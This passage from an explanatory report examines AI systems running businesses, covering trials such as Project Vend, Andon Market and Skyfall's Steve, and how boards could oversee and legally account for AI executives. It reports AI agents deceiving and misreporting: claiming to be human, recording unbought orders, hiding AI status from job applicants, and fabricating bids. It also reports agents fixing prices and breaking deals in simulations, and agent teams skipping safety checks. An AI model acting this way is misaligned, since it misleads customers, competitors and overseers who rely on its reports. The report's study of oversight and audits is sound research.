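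Other experiments kept the manager's behaviour the same and changed only who seemed to be responsible for it. HKUST (2025), a university in Hong Kong, reported that people thought a manager less benevolent when they believed the same email or decision came from an AI. They strongly preferred a human manager when they wanted emotional support, for example in a crisis. Trinity College Dublin (2026) described an experiment by Hao Cui and Taha Yasseri in which a manager gave a bonus to one member of a team of three. People reacted more negatively to being passed over when the manager was an AI presented as female. A company might therefore make its AI executive more or less acceptable just by changing its name or voice.

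### Good, weak and missing evidence

There is hardly any direct evidence on how well AI does at negotiating or at handling crises. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which AI was less effective than people at collecting debts by phone, but that task is very different from negotiating a merger. The main evidence on crises is that GPT-4o handled shocks poorly in the simulated car company and that people prefer a human manager when they are in distress.

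The ratings below are for the evidence about AI's ability, whether that ability is high or low.

| Task | Good evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating capital | – | Moving money between divisions, setting budgets in simulations | Large investments in real companies |
| Choosing people | Interviewing for entry-level jobs | – | Appointing senior managers |
| Coordinating | – | Rating and paying workers | Leading a team of people |
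| Setting direction | Forecasting events | Writing and judging business plans, board discussion, conditional forecasts | Choosing a real company's strategy |
| Negotiating and representing | – | Collecting debts | Major deals, speaking for the company |
| Handling crises | – | Shocks in a simulation | Leading staff through a real crisis |

AI does best at collecting information or making predictions for somebody else to use. The most surprising gap in the research is on coordinating people, because that is the task where there is the strongest evidence that a good manager makes a difference. None of these experiments had an AI assign work, watch for bottlenecks and keep a team motivated. Researchers could test this with few changes to Weidmann and colleagues' laboratory experiment, by putting an AI in the manager's place and randomly assigning it several teams of people.

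## What has happened when AI was put in charge of real businesses?

AI has run office vending machines, a gift shop, a café and a few small software businesses. The vending machines lost money at first but later made a profit in most weeks. The gift shop has lost much of its starting money. AI hasn't run the software businesses long enough to judge the results.

### A shop in an office fridge

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the startup behind Vending-Bench, let a version of Anthropic's AI, Claude, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payments. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the AI, nicknamed Claudius, lost money.

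Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and acted as its wholesaler without telling it. According to Anthropic, when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced an end to its discount codes, then brought them back within days. It spent a night and a morning claiming to be human, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

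Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, but started a second phase with newer models. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and take payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having weeks with a loss.

Claudius also got a chief executive, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, whose job was to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunding a $20 item gives up as much revenue as ten 10% discounts on the same item. Seymour refused just over 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius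 and shared many of its blind spots.

Anthropic gave more credit to procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. That would fit the Indian textile experiment, where routines raised productivity under the same owners. However, Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees grew tired of trying to trick Claudius, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

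Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system in their own newsroom. The system gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. According to a passage from the newspaper quoted on Hacker News, Seymour accepted a forged document in which the board suspended Seymour's authority, and everything became free. A company with thousands of customers has to expect that a few would forge such a document, even though most wouldn't.

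By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was saying of the vending machine that he didn't "think humans can do much better". *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives no human results to support this. Fortune's staff had also asked another Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. Faced with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded things as bought that weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. Petersson said that such agents are good at a single task but get overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. A chief executive's week is much closer to a hundred parallel tasks than to one.

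### A gift shop with a $100,000 budget

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease, gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and interviewed and hired the staff. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona has had full authority over a café's operations. Lichtenberg reports that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection.

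Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the balance had fallen by $38,800 to $61,200 after about five months. Andon Labs blamed Luna's leniency and poor business sense, but the rent is probably at least as important. Accounting Today put it at $7,500 a month, which comes to $37,500 over five months. That explains nearly the whole loss if Luna's budget covers the rent. If Andon Labs pays it separately, the shop really lost about $76,000.

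Visitors found plenty of other problems. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) mentioned apparently random stock, far too many candles and no price tags. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reported that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor. Customers pay by talking to Luna on a telephone. When two doctors visited in June, Luna was offline and the employee had no authority to take their money. It took them about two weeks of emails to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. Luna had in effect made itself indispensable, and its large presence effect came from organising the shop so badly that sales stopped whenever it was away.

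Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found the shop's revenue "lagging far behind" the cost of running the AI, Luna. It also quotes a clerk who felt "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and kept asking staff to remove it. When it sent the clerk to check something at the back, he sometimes ignored it because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He would have deserved some of the credit if sales had been good.

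The shop may not have been prioritizing profit. Its lead employee told Axios that "we're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

The shop was still open in December. A tablet pictured in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop's money has more than halved since September. The tablet also listed the model as Claude Fable 5.2, whereas press reports from August named older ones, so the shop's results don't come from a single model.

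### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* that Luna had dismissed an employee, though "fired" somewhat overstates Luna's responsibility.

Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna gave warnings and arranged training, but took no contractual action. The employee also bought snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission, and on another occasion left the shop unattended. According to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Luna had told the employee to "STOP".

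Andon Labs eventually stepped in and told Luna to search its memory for the rules and, as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), to consider whether the employee "is really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal, and suggested that a human should have the conversation. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the original interview.

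The public facts about the lateness come almost entirely from the employer, because the dismissed worker is anonymous and press accounts do not give the worker's side. A colleague told Pirate Wires (2026) that the worker had been unreliable and strange to work with. The colleague called Luna "a damn near non-entity" and said the job was the easiest he had ever had. He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. But Ynetnews reported that employees found working for an AI "nauseating".

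The dismissal is weak evidence that AI can manage people. The decision was easy once someone had pointed out the problem and the relevant rule, and hinted at the answer. People did the harder part, which was noticing that a familiar annoyance had become a reason to act. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and reported that the most advanced ones made the same decision. Unless the replays left out the reminder, they don't show whether those models would have acted on their own.

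Petersson said that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much earlier, so the AI was too lenient here. But he also warned that AI companies are training models to be more ruthless. Luna's hiring may be more troubling than its leniency. It offered some people jobs after one phone call of five to 15 minutes, and did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. According to The Next Web, Luna reasoned that disclosing this in the job advertisement would put off good applicants.

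### Skyfall's three companies

In July 2026, Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and have its AI run it. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while humans would keep only legal duties such as signing documents and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS. Skyfall aimed to double the company's revenue within six months and promised to publish its failures as well as its successes. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, described a more gradual handover, with human involvement shrinking over time. The founders had first tried their AI on the computer game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*.

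In November Skyfall AI announced that it had bought three businesses and was running them on a system called Steve, which it calls the world's first AI CEO. Steve uses a model of each business, written as a computer program, to simulate possible actions before choosing one. It compares each result with its forecast and can rewrite parts of its own software. A separate program checks every action against the owner's rules, then blocks it, holds it for the owner's approval, or lets it run with or without notifying the owner. For example, an owner might let Steve refund up to $30 and require approval for anything more.

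Skyfall describes the businesses as autonomous, but it also states in its announcement that a human owner sets the direction and "makes business-critical decisions". This gives the AI much less authority than the July plan implied. That may well be sensible, but the owner, in this case Skyfall, would be partly responsible for a good result.

Skyfall reported the early results itself. Monthly revenue at the first business grew to 2.3 times its earlier level in three months. Revenue at the second stopped falling after five years of decline, and Steve had been running the third for only a week. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, puts the first increase at 127.7% and reports that another business was still 3% below its level at purchase.

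There are several reasons not to make much of the 127.7% revenue growth. Skyfall measured it over a quarter but had run the business on Steve for only "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. The figure also measures revenue, not profit, and a company can usually increase revenue by spending more on advertising. A small business can grow by this percentage with few new customers. Going from $1,000 a month to $2,277, for example, would take only a few dozen. Finally, Skyfall had results from two businesses. If one in ten tiny software companies would more than double its revenue in a quarter anyway, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two would do so.

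Skyfall said it would publish anonymized dashboards of each business's goals, decisions and results. Outsiders could follow Steve's work but could not check the figures against the company's accounts. Steve's forecasts could be more useful than the revenue figures. If Skyfall published each forecast, with its confidence level, before acting on it, anyone could later check whether Steve's 80% predictions came true about 80% of the time. That accuracy would be harder to achieve by luck than one good quarter, though it would not prove that Steve's actions caused the results.

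Even without good figures, one incident suggests that a company staffed by AI agents needs a way to settle internal disputes, as Hollis, the imaginary restaurant chain, does. During a website update, two of Steve's agents kept handing the job back to each other, and one of them lacked the access to do it. According to Skyfall, Steve then changed its own software so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes.

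### A title without much authority

Companies appointed AI executives before these trials. In 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, made a virtual executive called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. NetDragon presented the system largely as a source of data and analysis to support decisions, which people could use whatever the system's title. We can't learn anything from the subsidiary's later results without knowing which decisions Tang Yu could make without a person's agreement and how often people overruled it. The results may also partly reflect other executives' work, since "rotating" normally means that several executives take turns in the post.

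### What these trials can and can't tell a board

| Business | Time under AI | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | Restocked, acted as wholesaler | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Several months | Restocked, checked purchases, corrected bad decisions | Profit in most weeks by the end |
| Andon Market | Since April 2026 | Served customers, prompted and carried out the dismissal | Down about $40,000 by September |
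| Skyfall's first business | Over two months | Set goals, made critical decisions | Monthly revenue up 127.7%, according to Skyfall |

None of these trials measured how a person would have done in the AI's place. A person given the same lease and the same $100,000 might also have lost $40,000 in five months, because new shops often lose money. The vending business might have made twice as much if a competent student had run it. The trials therefore provide hardly any evidence about whether AI gets better results than the people it would replace.

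The operators also have interests in the outcome, though not always in success. Skyfall wants to sell Steve. Andon Labs earns money by testing AI models, so an entertaining failure can be good publicity, and Barmann called the shop partly a stunt. But in September the company released Pion, a system for letting AI agents run any organisation, so it now also has a reason to want Luna to do well. Anthropic published a lot of embarrassing detail about its own model, which makes its account of the failures fairly credible, but we can't tell from it which failures will persist in later models.

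The trials are much better at exposing problems that nobody thought to put in a simulation. Seymour was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 American law forbids. Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. In a simulated company, customers forge documents and clerks ignore instructions only if the designers included that behavior. Even without a comparison company, a single incident in a trial proves that a problem can happen, but it can't show how often it happens or whether human managers have it less often.

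Simulated profits may also be a poor guide to real ones. Fable 5 did very well in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, but the company's real shop has lost money. The comparison is rough, because the shop has staff and used other models much of the time. Petersson said the AI does best in the simplest businesses.

### A better trial

Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one. This is cheap and might reveal some obvious mistakes. But if the shadow AI raises a price, no real customer sees the increase, so the company never learns how many would have left.

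A more informative trial would use a chain with many similar small shops, such as coffee kiosks. Researchers would pair kiosks with similar past sales and rents, then randomly assign an AI manager to one kiosk in each pair and a human manager to the other. A third group could follow a fixed rule. Researchers could use the chain's records to measure how much profit normally varies and calculate how many pairs they need. Random assignment would prevent the operator from giving the AI its most promising sites. The chain should avoid advertising the AI to customers, since some people visited Andon Market only because an AI ran it, but it would have to tell staff and job applicants.

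Both kinds of manager should have the same budget, spending limits and staff. The humans should be free to use ordinary AI tools, as they would in practice. The researchers should record every time someone rescues a manager, and subtract the cost of that help from the manager's profit. Suppose an AI's kiosk makes $6,000 a month before management costs and a human's makes $7,000. The AI costs $500 to run and the human $2,500, so the AI seems $1,000 ahead. If engineers also spend 30 hours a month helping the AI, at $60 an hour, it is $800 behind.

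The trial should last at least two years, long enough for the effects of neglect to appear. An independent group should hold the data and publish every kiosk's outcome, including closures.

Skyfall could run a smaller test almost immediately. It has set aside $2 million to buy five more startups. It could leave their existing managers in charge at first and switch one business to Steve every two months, in random order, instead of switching each one as soon as it is bought. There are 120 possible orders, so if Steve made no difference, the real order would have only a 1 in 120 chance of fitting the results best. This is Berry and Fowler's shuffling test, with the shuffle done in advance. Five businesses would be enough to detect only a very large effect, which is what Skyfall hopes for.

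Even the kiosk trial would reveal little about mergers or choosing a new line of business, because kiosk managers don't make those decisions. The trial would also need more than one AI model. If the same model ran every AI kiosk, a trick that worked on one would work on all of them, and a single outage could stop sales at all of them at once.

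## Can a board supervise an AI executive?

Oversight is the ability of a board, owner or regulator to see what an executive is doing, judge it and stop it in time. Few boards could experiment on dozens of kiosks, so most would have to judge an AI executive from a few years' results at one company, as they already do with people. Boards' record with human executives suggests that this is hard, partly because directors often mistake luck for skill.

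### Paying and dismissing for luck

In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) studied gains that chief executives could not have caused, such as the rise in an oil company's profit when the world oil price goes up. Pay rose as much for a dollar of profit from luck as for any other dollar. They also found that better-governed companies paid less for luck, which suggests that weak boards were part of the cause.

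Pay for luck seems to have become less common in American companies since the mid-2000s, and it may not always be a mistake. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* argues that a company with discretion over bonuses can more easily keep its promises about pay after a lucky year.

An AI needs no bonus, so the evidence on dismissals is more relevant than the evidence on pay. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. When an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability of a dismissal doubled. If, for example, 2% of chief executives lose their jobs in the good year and 4% in the bad one, half of those dismissed in the bad year would have kept their jobs in the good one. They found some signs that boards allowed for their industry's troubles, but the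 boards did not allow for them enough.

This result is disputed. Researchers who tried many versions of the analysis found that dismissals depend strongly on a company's own results, but that the link with its industry's results is fragile. Some dismissals in bad times may also be sensible, because a harsher market may reveal a weakness that an easier one had hidden. According to *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover*, dismissals rose after large tariff cuts exposed companies to more competition, especially at unproductive companies. The companies that dismissed their executives then improved relative to similar companies that did not.

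Appointing an AI would not prevent these errors, because the directors make them. Suppose an AI runs Marden, the imaginary toy company, and the company's return falls from 10% to 6% in a year when the average toy company's return falls from 8% to 3%. Marden's lead over its industry has grown from two percentage points to three. A board that looks only at Marden's own return might still switch the AI off, and might keep a bad AI when a boom raises returns across the industry.

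Amore and Schwenen found in *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs* that lucky chief executives tend to move to new companies at higher pay. Luck could spread further with AI, because a supplier can sell a lucky AI to hundreds of companies at once, while a person can usually run only one. If 50 companies try equally good AI executives, the best result will typically be more than two standard deviations above average by chance alone, and the supplier would presumably use that company in its advertisements.

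### A chief executive with a private AI adviser

AI can also change what directors hear when the chief executive is a person. Ferreira and Li show how, using a mathematical model of a chief executive who can consult an AI privately.

In the model, the chief executive finds a possible deal and learns whether she can assess it herself. If she can't, she may ask the board, which succeeds with probability 0.6 in their example. But asking reveals the gap in her knowledge. A newcomer could assess half of all deals on average, while someone who has just failed could assess only a third, so a tough board will replace her. The owners choose *π*, the probability that the board is tough, by choosing how independent its directors are. If *w* is her bonus for a successful deal and *B* is what keeping the job is worth to her, she asks for help only if

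0.6*w* + (1 − *π*)*B* ≥ *B*.

Now give her an AI that has a 0.2 probability of solving a problem she can't. Saying nothing to the board becomes more attractive, and the condition becomes

0.6*w* + (1 − *π*)*B* ≥ 0.2*w* + *B*.

Rearranging shows that *π* can be at most 0.4*w*/*B*, down from 0.6*w*/*B*. The board still gives better advice than the AI, so the owners want her to keep asking the board, and they appoint friendlier directors. A friendlier board makes it less risky for her to look for deals, so the owners can also pay her a smaller bonus, which lowers the limit on *π* further.

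The figures below use the same values as Ferreira and Li's graphs. A successful deal is worth 1, *B* is 0.048, and the effort of looking for a deal lowers the chief executive's payoff by 0.02.

| | Without AI | With a private AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a successful deal | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| Chance that the board is tough | 50% | 28% |
| Chance that the first chief executive loses her job | 25% | 14% |
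| Company's expected profit over two periods | 1.565 | 1.563 |

The chief executive in this model never takes the AI's advice instead of the board's. But because she could, the owners make the board friendlier to prevent it.

The values are illustrative, not estimates from real companies, and even in this example profit falls by only about 0.1%. If the AI also makes the chief executive better at her own work, profit can rise, though the board still becomes friendlier. Giving the directors AI as well reverses the effect only if it improves their advice much more than it helps her.

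The argument depends on the board being a better adviser than the AI, which may not stay true. It also requires that nobody can tell whether the AI's answer is right before trying it, that the company can't promise the chief executive a large severance payment, and that it can't see whether she uses AI. A company that could require her to share her AI conversations with the board might avoid much of the problem.

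The model describes a human chief executive, who hides her weaknesses because she would lose *B* if the board dismissed her. If an AI gains nothing from keeping the job, *B* is zero, and the board can be as tough as it likes without giving the AI a reason to hide its weaknesses. But the AI's supplier would lose a contract if the board dismissed the AI, and the supplier's training affects how readily the AI admits that it needs help.

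### What changes when the AI decides

An AI executive can leave a complete record of its work, but the record may be too long for anyone to read. TechFeed reported that one run of Andon Labs' simulation of a year in a vending business uses 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a director would need 3,000 to 5,000 hours, or roughly two working years, to read it all.

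A director who reads a random sample of an AI's decisions would find common faults but would probably miss rare ones. If 10 of 10,000 decisions are disastrous, a director who checks 200 has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. Even when the director does find one, the AI will usually have acted on it already.

The AI's explanations may also omit its real reasons. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival vending businesses in a simulation. They used an AI classifier and the simulation's own records to flag false claims, manipulation, threats and price-fixing. They also had summaries of the sender's reasoning for 218 of the flagged emails, but only 33 of these summaries confirmed bad intent. The other senders may have been confused, or the summaries may have left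 out their reasons. Another 69 emails looked innocent, but the sender's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misleading someone. Reasoning records can therefore help a board find misconduct, but a record that shows no bad intent is only weak evidence that the AI was honest.

A supplier can change an AI executive overnight by releasing a new version. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 no longer used the deceptive tactics of earlier versions but earned less money. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had partly returned to those tactics. A model's supplier is also a poor guide to its conduct. In the study by Li and colleagues, misconduct rates varied more than four times as much among models from the same supplier as among supplier averages. Averages vary less than individual models, but with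 three to five models per supplier, averaging alone would explain a ratio of only about two.

If many companies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose that each of 20 companies has a 5% chance of a ruinous error in a given year. On average, one company fails each year, whoever runs them. If 20 executives err independently, the chance that five or more companies fail in the same year is about 0.3%. If one model runs all 20 companies and makes identical errors at each, there is a 5% chance that they all fail. Each company's risk is the same in both cases, but its lenders and suppliers might not survive if all 20 fail.

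Boards usually allow for luck by comparing their company with the industry average, and shared errors also undermine this comparison. If most toy companies use the same AI and it misjudges what children want, profits fall across the industry, so a board making that comparison will see nothing wrong. It needs to compare its company with ones run by people or different models. Li and colleagues cite research in which collusion between AI agents weakened when the agents differed, so price fixing may also be easier between identical models.

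An AI executive has advantages for a board. Directors can test it before appointing it, which they can hardly do with a person. If it decides to close a factory, they can give it the same documents again with one fact changed and see whether it makes the same decision. They can also dismiss it without a payoff or a lawsuit. These advantages depend on the supplier keeping the old version available, and on the AI behaving in tests as it does at work. Being able to dismiss it easily also helps little if nobody else can run the company the next day.

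### Told to make a profit

The agents in Li and colleagues' study were told to run their businesses profitably, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited dishonesty. Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of the agents' emails as misconduct, which occurred in all 20 simulated years and in 59 of the 79 businesses. About 65% of the flagged emails contained a false claim, and about 21% involved coordinating prices or otherwise colluding against customers.

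Eugene Soltes, who studied the same simulation with Harper Jung, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the misconduct they observed "was not an accident". That seems right about price-fixing but less certain about the false claims. Li and colleagues' main classifier examined the available reasoning behind 131 emails with false claims and found no confirmed intent in any of them. However, the agents could have checked all 137 of their false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73% of these cases they had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. Whether the AI was dishonest or careless may not matter to a supplier who is still unpaid.

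Misconduct also seems to spread between agents. An agent that had recently received a dishonest or collusive email from a rival had 1.65 times the usual odds of sending one back. Among the 12 models Li and colleagues could compare, those that made more money on their own behaved neither better nor worse. Boards therefore can't count on a more capable model to behave better.

Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". In other simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals in the vending contest, so its misconduct did not obviously help it.

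In July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made up bids from competing suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed reported that it broke 11 agreements with rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two. Sol had proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

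Days before these results appeared, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be correct because the tests differed, but a board that relied only on the supplier's test would have missed the problem.

The agents may behave better when their actions would harm real people. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". But according to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has shown that models reliably distinguish simulations from real work.

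A plain instruction may prevent some of this. In a pricing experiment reported in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), AI agents told to maximise profit and avoid collusion had an average profit gain of 0.000. On the usual scale, 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is a monopoly's profit. Those agents only set prices, so the instruction might work less well on agents that exchange emails with their rivals for a year.

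### When checking is nobody's job

An AI executive may be a team of agents, like Skyfall's Steve. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445.

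The teams tended to save money and miss more patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news, which required weighing readership against avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A board therefore can't assume a team that is careful with one kind of decision will be careful with another.

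Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it if they did. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers allowed for these three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and in the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

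The attempted remedies are better evidence because the researchers changed how the teams worked and compared the results. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but did not reliably help in the other task. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change anyone's work. The specification alone helped a little, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they did not check more often.

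In a third set of tasks, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the proposals' ethical ratings above those of a single agent. This resembles a company's internal auditor reporting to the board instead of the chief executive. All these agents were Claude models, so teams of other suppliers' models may respond differently.

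### Limits, audits and a way back

Directors can start by limiting what the AI may do, whatever their legal duties require. The company's payment and pricing systems should enforce the limits, since an AI can forget or misread an instruction. Spending limits also have to cover totals, because an AI that may spend up to $10,000 per order without permission could place 1,000 orders of $9,900 each and commit $9.9 million. A board could also block the AI from all contact with competitors unless a person approves the message.

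Approval thresholds have to be set so that reviewers get only as many proposals as they have time to check. If an AI makes 2,000 proposals a week and a careful review takes 15 minutes, one full-time reviewer can handle 160. She should get the 160 that could do the most damage. The board could test whether she is really checking by slipping in 20 deliberately bad proposals over several months. If she approves eight, human approval is much weaker protection than it sounds. TechRepublic makes the related point that letting agents report problems to a person is not oversight if nothing changes when they do.

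The auditor should be independent of both the AI and its supplier, and should not rely on a single AI model to detect misconduct. Li and colleagues' AI classifier apparently caught only four of the seven cases of misconduct in a sample of 50 emails that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. Their full process flagged 12.6% of all the emails, but 16.6% were flagged by at least one of three versions that used models from different suppliers. Auditors could look hardest at periods when stock is low or a rival has just behaved badly, though the link between low stock and misconduct was weaker when other models classified the emails. They also need to ask customers and suppliers, because a company's own accounts won't show harm to others, such as the losses Sol caused its rivals in CEO Arena.

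The board needs people who can take over from an AI executive. *Changing of the Guards* found that companies with succession plans learned faster about their chief executives' ability and based dismissals mainly on information specific to the company. This may be because such companies are better run, but planning a replacement at least forces a board to decide what it expects from the job. For an AI executive, the plan should name the people who would take charge and give them the passwords, the supplier contacts and a current list of the company's commitments. The AI should have no way to block or delay the handover.

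Only a drill can show whether the plan works. The board could switch the AI off for one randomly chosen week each quarter and let the deputies run the company. If sales stop, as they did at Andon Market when Luna was offline, the board would find out before an emergency. Because the weeks are random, the board could also use the drills to estimate the AI's presence effect, although detecting anything but a large effect would take years.

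## Who is accountable when an AI executive causes harm?

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. An AI cannot pay damages or be imprisoned, so someone else has to bear the consequences. The candidates are the company, its directors, any human with an executive title, and the firms that built and ran the AI.

### Who may hold the post

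Section 141(b) of Delaware's company law requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being, so an AI can't sit on a Delaware board. It can't join a board committee either, because only directors may serve on one. A company's charter can transfer the board's powers, but only to a "person or persons".

Section 142 of the Delaware Code requires a company to have whatever officers it needs to sign legal documents and share certificates, and one officer must record the meetings. The section doesn't explicitly require officers to be natural persons, but this is weak support for an AI chief executive because it refers to the "person" who holds an office. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, also treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A court would therefore probably regard an AI "chief executive" as software that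 the board uses. The AI could still do much of the job, since American law generally recognises contracts that software makes without human review.

In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one human director. Other companies have been able to serve as its remaining directors, but an AI cannot because it is not a legal person. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, so a director who approved whatever an AI proposed might break the law even if the AI was usually right.

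German law is stricter about who can be chief executive. The chief executive of a German stock corporation sits on its management board, whose members must all be natural persons. If the company sues board members for carelessness, they have to prove that they were careful, whereas in Delaware the claimant generally has to prove carelessness.

### How much a board may hand over

Delaware boards can delegate a great deal. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a chief executive's contract promised him a large payment if the directors interfered unreasonably with his running of the company. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because the directors could still overrule him if they were willing to pay. By the same reasoning, a board could probably let an AI close factories as long as the directors could stop it. A contract that prevented them from switching the AI off would be much harder to defend.

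Directors who choose an AI carefully and turn out to be wrong are unlikely to be liable. According to the State of Delaware, directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, but certain legal presumptions favor their business decisions. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on information from officers or employees, or on an outside expert, who must be a "person". An AI's report might count as a company record, or a human officer could check it and present it as her own, but directors who rely on the AI alone can't be sure of this protection.

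Directors also have a duty to monitor. Under *Caremark* (1996), they are liable if they don't try to set up a system for reporting on the company's risks, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. Claimants have to show bad faith, so they seldom win. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety.

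English courts also require directors to supervise the work they delegate. After hidden losses by the trader Nick Leeson destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, a court disqualified several of its directors for failing to do this. An AI executive makes this duty harder to meet if it also writes the board's reports, because the directors' reporting system then depends on the executive they are meant to monitor.

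### Bills that would ban AI executives

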